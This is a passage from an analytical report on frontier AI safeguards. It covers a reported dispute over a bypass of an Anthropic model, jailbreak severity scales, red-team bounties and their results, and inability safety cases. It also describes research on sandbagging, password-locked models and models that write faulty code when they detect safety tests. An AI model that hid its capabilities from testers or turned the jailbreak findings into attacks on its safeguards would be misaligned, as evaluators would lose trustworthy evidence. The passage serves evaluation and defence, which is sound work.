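The detailed sequence of events rests on anonymous sources. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in the Politico story *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the bypass with the White House on June 11. Senior officials then spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. One of Politico's sources said Amazon was responding to a request for feedback, but Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy brought it up on a scheduled call about something else. Amodei reportedly argued in three phone calls that the bypass did not amount to a jailbreak. Officials were unmoved and thought Amazon's findings were proof enough, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which summarizes Politico's reporting.

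The researchers got past a safeguard, which is a jailbreak by the ordinary definition. Anthropic later classed it as a minor one that reached only the "safety margin" of probably benign requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. The company's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and, for the exploit demonstration, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

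This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the flaws Amazon's researchers happened to find set only a lower limit on what the technique could elicit from Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. The most convincing support would be a test of the technique on problems that weaker models cannot solve.

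If accurate, the Amazon report refutes the claim that users can never get Fable 5 to find software flaws. Anthropic had not claimed this, and had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist. It complained that recalling models over them would halt releases across the industry, which seems right if every narrow jailbreak is grounds for a recall. The government could reply that some narrow jailbreaks are dangerous, but the two sides had not agreed on how to tell which ones are.

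*White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) describes discussions about common benchmarks for future jailbreaks. These would cover how far the attacker bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities this exposed and what the practical consequences were. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to named organisations on June 26. Four days later, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models.

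According to Lutnick's final letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own, longer list includes early access for government testers to both models and safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about whether the next jailbreak would count.

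### Grading severity

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed a shared system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak by the capability gained, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The system is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

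After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a separate draft that gives a better idea of how such grading could work, although the two systems might grade the same jailbreak differently. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
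|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds up specialists |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

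The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been real and the jailbreak would have received a level above CJS-0. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to do the same thing is CJS-0, because the baseline has changed and every scanner now detects the flaw.

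A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak. But if the baseline includes other AI models, one developer's weak safeguards can lower the grade of a jailbreak on another developer's model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time in every domain it tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Help that anyone can get from such a model arguably counts as already available. As poorly defended models improve, more kinds of dangerous help could be graded CJS-0 even as the total risk rises.

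The scale also assigns a lower capability gain to a technique if only some of its answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, because the attacker has to supply the missing judgement. This is reasonable for a laboratory protocol, since a novice might need weeks to discover a mistake. It is less reassuring for computer code, since an attacker can often run each version and keep the one that works. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting graders raise the level for a single output that is severe enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

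A confidential technique also gets a lower grade because it scores zero for discoverability. The grade helps a developer decide what to fix first, but a secret technique still refutes the absolute claim. If the technique leaked, its grade could rise suddenly without any change to the model.

A severity grade is also not a probability. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, looks for lessons in CVSS and in EPSS, a later system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw in the near future. Security teams wanted both because a severe flaw may go unused while attackers exploit a milder one every day. A severity grade can help a developer estimate expected harm, but it cannot replace $\varepsilon$ in a bounded claim because it does not measure how many attackers would find a jailbreak within their budget.

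### Why tests disagree about which models hold

In July 2026 Cisco found that none of the models it tested fully resisted requests for information about biological weapons. Its researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). Two days after that article, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while two other models were each broken for under $300.

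Both results can be true. Cisco's finding bears on the claim that a model is fully resistant, which a single leak refutes. FAR.AI measured what it would cost to jailbreak a model reliably, and a model that leaks occasionally can pass that test. FAR.AI was also looking for something narrower, assistance with an attack, while "information about biological weapons" could include material from an encyclopaedia. A grader who accepts such material will record far more successes than one who accepts only correct instructions that a novice could not have found elsewhere.

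The security company Gray Swan uses another definition, the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on biological weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts with a 1.4% chance each would have about even odds of breaking the safeguards at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer might ban the account before the fiftieth. Still, testers could fairly describe GPT-6.2 Astra either as resisting almost every attempt or as not fully resistant.

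Differences in the definition of success do not explain all of the variation in results. FAR.AI tested its four models under identical conditions, so the large difference in cost between them suggests that some safeguards really are stronger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure rate was near total, so it would do badly under almost any definition. Cisco's 88% is also too high to dismiss as a rare leak. That figure is consistent with FAR.AI's results if it came from a weakly defended model, but if it came from a model like Fable 5, the most likely explanation is that Cisco counted much milder answers as successes.

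Product names add to the confusion because "Claude" and "ChatGPT" each cover several models. When Fable's classifiers flag a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, so an answer from Claude may not come from the model with the strongest safeguards. The definition of success probably explains much of the disagreement about the best-defended models, but little of the gap between those models and the rest. Specialists could check this by grading the answers that Cisco obtained against what the same attacker could have found without AI.

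## The argument that the model lacks the capability

Nobody would need to argue about jailbreaks if the model had no dangerous help to give. A developer who can show this has an inability argument, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set one out in detail for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They also list "defeaters", which are ways a claim could turn out false despite the evidence for it. Stripped down, the argument has four premises:

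1. To cause the harm, an attacker needs the model to have certain capabilities.
2. A set of test tasks stands in for those capabilities, so a model that fails the tasks lacks them.
3. The model fails the tasks even when testers try hard to get its best performance.
4. Users will not get more out of the model than the testers did.

### From threats to test tasks

The template describes each threat by an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker. Nobody can test every threat, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ones. They reason that a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't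 help with a sophisticated one.

That inference is unsafe because models don't necessarily acquire skills in the same order as people do. A model could fail a task that an apprentice finds easy and still be good at one that an apprentice finds hard. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, performance can differ greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one is not enough to judge how much a model would help in another.

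No one can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has seen yet, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. An inability argument that covers all cyber risk therefore includes a promise about what the developer will do later. Goemans and colleagues admit that the harm may come too quickly for the developer to respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

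The test tasks in the template are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a practice computer system. They are easy to grade, but a developer needs evidence that they predict success in real attacks. It also needs to know which score matters, and the best way to find out is to give the same tasks to non-experts and apprentices who have only ordinary internet search. In studies where people work with the model, participants may try less hard than a criminal would, which would make the results understate how much the model helps. A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick tasks the model is bad at, so outsiders should check the selection.

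Test flaws undermine this argument when they make a capable model score low, but not when they inflate its score. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons, where random guessing would score about 25%. A flaw like this makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is. It may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but it won't produce a false claim of inability.

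### What users can add after the tests

The most mundane of these mistakes is failing to get the model's best performance. Testers have some advantages over users. They can use a helpful-only model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. If the threat comes from sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to use the best methods known, which include refining the prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, building software that lets it work through long tasks, and fine-tuning it. They want testers to continue until further effort brings little improvement.

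Users outnumber testers and have more time. The AI Security Institute's most thorough tests take several weeks, while users can experiment for as long as the model is available. Some will build better tools than the testers had and share them. The institute therefore suggests testing again when outsiders release new software for running models as agents, or when a developer starts to offer fine-tuning. A government with a private collection of software flaws might also have better training examples than the testers, which would help if it could fine-tune the model. In its first year, the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the most a well-motivated actor could achieve.

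Users can also spend more on computation while the model runs, for example by making more attempts. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows ten attempts per task will see at least one success about 18% of the time. An attacker who pays for 200 attempts will get at least one about 98% of the time.

A developer therefore has to leave a margin. If $s$ is the best score the testers obtained, $g$ is the most that users might add, and $\tau$ is the score at which the model becomes dangerous, the argument needs

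$$s + g < \tau.$$

In the protein test that OpenAI cites for GPT-6 Astra, the best score was 0.20 below the provisional threshold, so the argument holds only if later methods raise the score by less than 0.20. Nobody can measure this gain $g$ in advance, but a developer can look at how much people improved the scores of earlier models after release. The developer can also set the threshold $\tau$ low, as Goemans and colleagues recommend, to protect against attackers with better methods or data.

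### Capabilities that testers fail to find

A model can have a capability that it doesn't show under ordinary testing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as *exhibiting* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and as *possessing* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself, so a model that can translate French words only with a dictionary in the prompt doesn't possess the ability to translate them. An inability argument has to show that the model doesn't possess the capability, and failed prompts can't establish this because a better prompt may exist.

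Fine-tuning can reveal capabilities that prompting misses. To measure how well it does this, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues created such models by training ones with about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

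On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on others too. Examples written by a weaker model recovered less, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without good examples, rewarding only the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

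The result about weak examples is worrying for the most capable models, because there may be no stronger model to write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think it weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude. A later experiment is more encouraging. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to write subtly faulty code when it saw signs of a safety test. Its code passed about 65% of checks normally and about 20% when those signs were present. Reinforcement learning could not recover the ability from the most strongly locked version. Training on a smaller model's solutions, with the poor ones removed, fully restored it in about 100 steps. Weak examples may therefore be good enough if testers can tell which are right.

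Fine-tuning doesn't always beat prompting, though. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), compared the two on models with hidden capabilities, and according to Jang and colleagues it found methods based on fine-tuning generally the most effective. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested Hofstätter's models again in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* and got more mixed results. Some of these models have password locks, while others have had the ability suppressed by circuit-breaking, which is training that scrambles how a model processes chosen material.

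| Model | Accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 58% | 28% | 52% |
| Password-locked, assistant version | 51% | 18% | 52% |
| Circuit-broken, base version | 27% | 58% | 57% |
| Circuit-broken, assistant version | 28% | 29% | 39% |

Selective training, a new method, adjusts only a few internal components of the model. Niyigaba and colleagues choose them by comparing the model's activity when it performs at full ability with its activity when it underperforms. No method in the table was best on every model. Ordinary fine-tuning also gave inconsistent results, with a spread of 17 percentage points either side of the average over five runs on the password-locked base version. The training examples came from a pool of only 400 questions, so more data might have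 helped. Still, a tester who had used only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated the password-locked models. It seems wise to try several methods, repeat each one and take the highest score.

### When a model hides what it can do

Password locks are a stand-in for sandbagging, in which a model conceals its capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to see whether testers could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and gave some of the honest ones odd habits to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the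 five correctly.

To argue inability, the developer needs to know what the model can do, but doesn't need to know whether the model was hiding it. Training on one correct example of the test task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, which made it a poor method for detecting sandbagging, but a higher score is useful evidence of capability whatever caused the increase.

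However, training the contest's sandbaggers not to refuse recovered none of the missing performance, so a helpful-only model can still be sandbagging. The training that worked used an example of the task being tested, and training on examples of other tasks was unreliable. For the most dangerous tasks, testers may be unable or unwilling to write a correct example.

An easier check is to look for multiple-choice scores significantly below chance, because a model must know the right answers to avoid them. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to do badly tend to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers, so this check can miss them.

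Researchers deliberately made all of these models underperform. Full performance might be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms strategically without being made to. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought leading models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Jang and colleagues have since found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they learn enough about their situation. A model may also underperform without planning to. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Any of these causes can make a model perform worse for testers than it later does for users, which is the risk for misuse.

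### Removing the capability

A developer whose model has a dangerous capability can try to remove it and then argue that the resulting model lacks it. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing unlearning methods. In their own tests, circuit-breaking quickly lost its effect even when they trained the model on harmless encyclopaedia text. An unlearned model therefore resembles a password-locked one, and tests without fine-tuning could wrongly suggest that the knowledge is gone. Unlearning may still be useful against customers who cannot fine-tune the model, but the developer should count it as a safeguard rather than as evidence of inability.

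Filtering the training data keeps the model from learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. On one version of the biology test, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and they lost no unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took roughly 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the earlier methods.

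But filtering doesn't stop a model from using material that a user supplies. When the questions came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. That is fair for looking up a fact but, as with textbook answers, a novice may still need help using it. A much larger model might also be able to infer some of the missing facts from the rest of biology.

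Skills such as hacking may be harder to filter out than facts. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The cuts removed fewer than 10 of the roughly 57 percentage points that the uncut version had gained over K3.

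A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on understanding how code works and where it might fail, and Moonshot kept the training that teaches this. The cuts may also have come too late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts did not remove what K3 had already learned, which included some hacking skill. In tests by British and American government institutes, published by NIST, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

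Moonshot's claim is about how much the model adds to what attackers can already get, not whether it lacks the capability. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, slightly above the released K3.1 Pro. This claim has the same weakness as Anthropic's jailbreak grades, since both depend on a baseline that moves.

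### Where the argument works and where it fails

If a model really lacks a capability, an inability argument is better than any safeguard argument. No jailbreak can elicit the capability, so the developer doesn't have to predict attackers' methods or monitor their accounts. Honest users don't face false refusals. The argument can still hold if someone steals the weights, provided $g$ allows for whatever training the thief might do. It is also the most plausible support for the absolute claim, which Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out when the capability is absent.

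The strength of this argument depends on how far the model falls short of the capability threshold. If a small model still performs near chance after testers have fine-tuned it on good examples, given it tools and allowed it many attempts, users would have to find an enormous improvement that the testers missed. If a model falls just short of the threshold, one better tool could be enough to refute the argument.

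Once a model passes the tests, the developer can no longer use them to argue inability, even if the model is not dangerous. A model that succeeds at capture-the-flag exercises may still be unable to help someone attack a power grid, but the developer can't use those exercises as evidence that it is unable. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it turned on stricter protections because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction.

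Sometimes the developer should write harder tests, because the old ones may have been too easy. But it should set the new threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise it can keep looking until it finds a test that the model fails.

A developer might also make a capability available only to some users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering sensitive knowledge out of a hosted model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database that contains that knowledge. The public version would then lack the knowledge, and the safeguards would mainly have to protect the database. This might work for specialised biology. For hacking, the Kimi scores suggest that a developer would also have to remove much of the model's general coding ability, and few customers would want the resulting model.

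## What red teaming covers and what it leaves untested

Without an inability argument, a developer depends largely on red teams for its evidence. Whether their results support conclusions about what they didn't try depends on how well the tests covered the harmful tasks, the methods of attack, the attackers' skill and resources, the access configurations, and the period over which the claim has to hold.

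### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for safeguards it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It writes a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, has a model generate examples of both, and trains classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier screens the request, and another scores the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

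In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered a bounty for breaking a prototype. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that answered all ten could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if an automated grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in a helpful-only model's answer. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six.

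Those nine may overstate the danger. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grader, either by getting very long answers that happened to include the right things or by rewording the question until it was nearly harmless. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the bounty tested a system that Anthropic could not realistically have sold.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that breaking the demonstration was easier than a real attack,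 because participants could check each answer with an automatic grader and the company did not repair the classifiers during the week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four later systems, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives.

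| System | Model it guarded | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

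The rate at which testers found jailbreaks fell by almost three quarters between the oldest system and the newest, but they found only one jailbreak in 198,000 queries to the newest system. If the rate had stayed the same and discoveries were random, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none in that many queries. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the prizes and half of the questions between bounties. The improvement is probably real, but its size can't be established from these counts.

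According to a footnote about the third system, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in nearly full detail, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had therefore made 569,000 queries without finding something that another group could find.

### Specialists and crowds

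AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though the effort required has varied widely. On one leading system, an expert used a public method to get biological help in ten minutes. On another, released six months later, the same result took more than seven hours and a new method.

The seven-hour figure applies to one of the best-defended subjects. In his 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests and ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The time required also varied between companies' systems, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since greater capability alone has not made models much harder to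 jailbreak.

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies' team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour test concerned biology, so the shorter time does not show a decline. Six hours may even reflect progress in cyber safeguards, because the team had broken other models quickly outside biology.

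Davies calls time a rough metric. It leaves out the team's years of experience and existing tools. AISI's testers can also have advantages that customers lack. For one exercise, OpenAI gave them helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards so they could test others separately. An outsider with the same skill might need much longer than seven hours to find a jailbreak, although someone who obtained AISI's finished method could use it in minutes.

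Gray Swan instead relies on crowds, and has run 19 public competitions since September 2024, covering 147 models and paying more than $1 million in prizes. In its November 2026 challenge, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also tests 54 models against its own sets of biological and chemical attacks. The biological set broke GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9% of attempts, about twice the rate for the chemical set.

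### Tasks and methods

To cover the harmful tasks adequately, specialists would have to identify where an attacker needs help, and the red team would have to test requests from each of those points. The developer should not have seen the requests while building the safeguards. Eight or ten fixed questions cover only a small part of a weapons programme, and the results depend heavily on which questions are chosen. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty, only four reports contained answers to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. AISI has also seen systems answer some harmful requests in a defended category without any jailbreak. A team that tested only eight well-protected questions could miss such a gap.

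Automated testing can cover many more requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three other models rechecked every apparent success. But the attacks came from only four families of automated methods, whereas Anthropic's participants could try anything they could think of. Neither kind of test tried a wide range of methods on a wide range of tasks, so it would be wrong to add the two together.

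A list of forbidden questions also misses harmful workflows built from permissible steps, which OpenAI includes in its threat model. To test for these, a red team would need to pursue a goal over many conversations, and graders would need to judge the combined result.

The best evidence on attack methods comes from attackers who know how the defence works and change their approach after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports adaptive attacks that broke 12 published defences, most of which had looked nearly unbreakable in their original tests. Similarly, in the tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

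OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra partly address the problem. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and other attackers adapted over several turns. OpenAI reports the adaptive results by the number of attempts allowed, so with 100 attempts the model passes only if it resists all 100. This is much closer to a bounded claim than an average refusal rate is, but the tests cover only the main model, not the classifiers around it.

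Reusing old attacks can also make new models look more robust by comparison. OpenAI generated the fixed prompts by attacking earlier models, and acknowledges that those models score worse for that reason. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tests include attacks developed against Sol, part of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. A fairer comparison would give fresh attackers the same amount of time on each model. The same caution applies to Gray Swan's tracker, which draws attacks from the company's competitions.

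A red team should also attack the software that connects the safeguards. One report in Anthropic's first bounty initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the classifier, which is reasonable for judging the method. But the error does count against a claim about what users can elicit through an API, because an attacker could exploit it.

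Finally, testers need to check how much of its ability the model keeps under attack. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while asking it difficult but harmless science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A red team that found only the first attack would have underestimated what attackers can get from the model. The gap between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy much less.

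### Attackers and their budgets

A test covers the attackers in a bounded claim if the participants are at least as skilled, informed and motivated as those attackers, and have at least as much time and money. Bounties rarely offer enough to attract the strongest attackers. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty, or about $20 per hour of estimated work, and most participants presumably earned little or nothing. Someone who can break the best-defended systems could probably earn more elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants had little reason to improve a jailbreak once it produced answers half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

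Averages across a crowd can hide large differences in skill. In one set of figures from Gray Swan's competitions, covering 4,508 red-teamers and 5.7 million messages, only 1,179 people (about 26%) ever broke a model, but together they did so more than 157,000 times. The overall rate of 2.8% per attempt therefore describes neither group well. A developer should use the best participants' results to support a claim about skilled attackers, and recruit novices to support a claim about novices. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, which is plausible, but the developer would need to measure how much longer.

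Expert testing can reveal problems that affect more than one request. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak, and that it redesigned its safeguards in response instead of just patching the vulnerability. The redesigned system then needed new tests, because the old ones had been run on the system it replaced.

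### Configurations and time

The simplest way to cover every access configuration is to repeat the strongest attacks on each one. A developer could instead test only the weakest configuration, but then it needs evidence that no other is weaker. In practice, red teams often test only one configuration. Anthropic's first bounty covered a chatbot with preset questions, and Sharma and colleagues leave open how well the classifiers would work in other settings. An agent that reads files and runs code gives an attacker more places to put instructions than a chat window does. Comparing safeguards between companies is harder still. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge them or to compare them across models and deployments.

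Anthropic's public demonstration shows that the length of a test can change its result. If the demonstration had run for five days instead of seven, the company would have reported that nobody passed all eight questions. Attackers could keep trying for a year, although the company could also repair the system as it learned of attacks.

Safeguards can also change within days. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores for how well models handle biology requests change from day to day, and takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. A modification might fix one weakness and introduce another. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests on new models, which is a good way to catch old weaknesses returning. Finding new ones requires new attacks, ideally run on a published schedule by people who weren't involved in the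 previous round.

The timing of red teaming also determines what a developer can do about the weaknesses testers find. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI did not get to test Anthropic's September 2026 model before its release. AISI could still find weaknesses afterwards, but customers would already be using the model.

### Estimating what the testers missed

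Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, since they never see all of them. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, which tests software by sending it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. A red team could treat each distinct kind of jailbreak as a species.

The simplest method is a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct jailbreaks found against the effort spent. If the curve flattens, the team has probably found most of what it can. But a curve can look flat even when much more effort would turn up more jailbreaks. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that each new vulnerability tends to require exponentially more computing power. Suppose a red team finds two new kinds of jailbreak every time its total hours double. After 1,000 hours, it would need another 1,000 to find the next two, and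 might reasonably stop. Attackers who put in 10,000 hours between them would find about seven more than the team did.

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two teams. If one team finds $n_1$ kinds of jailbreak, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team finds 12 kinds and the other finds 10, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. However, the formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every kind is equally easy to find. Red-teamers read the same papers and try the same well-known tricks first. That makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, so the formula understates how many kinds remain unfound.

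A third method, the Good–Turing estimate, came out of codebreaking during the Second World War. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once in $n$ attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is roughly

$$U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that an attempt picked at random from the record has exactly an $f_1/n$ chance of containing a kind of jailbreak found in no other attempt. If the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, it should be about as likely to produce a new kind.

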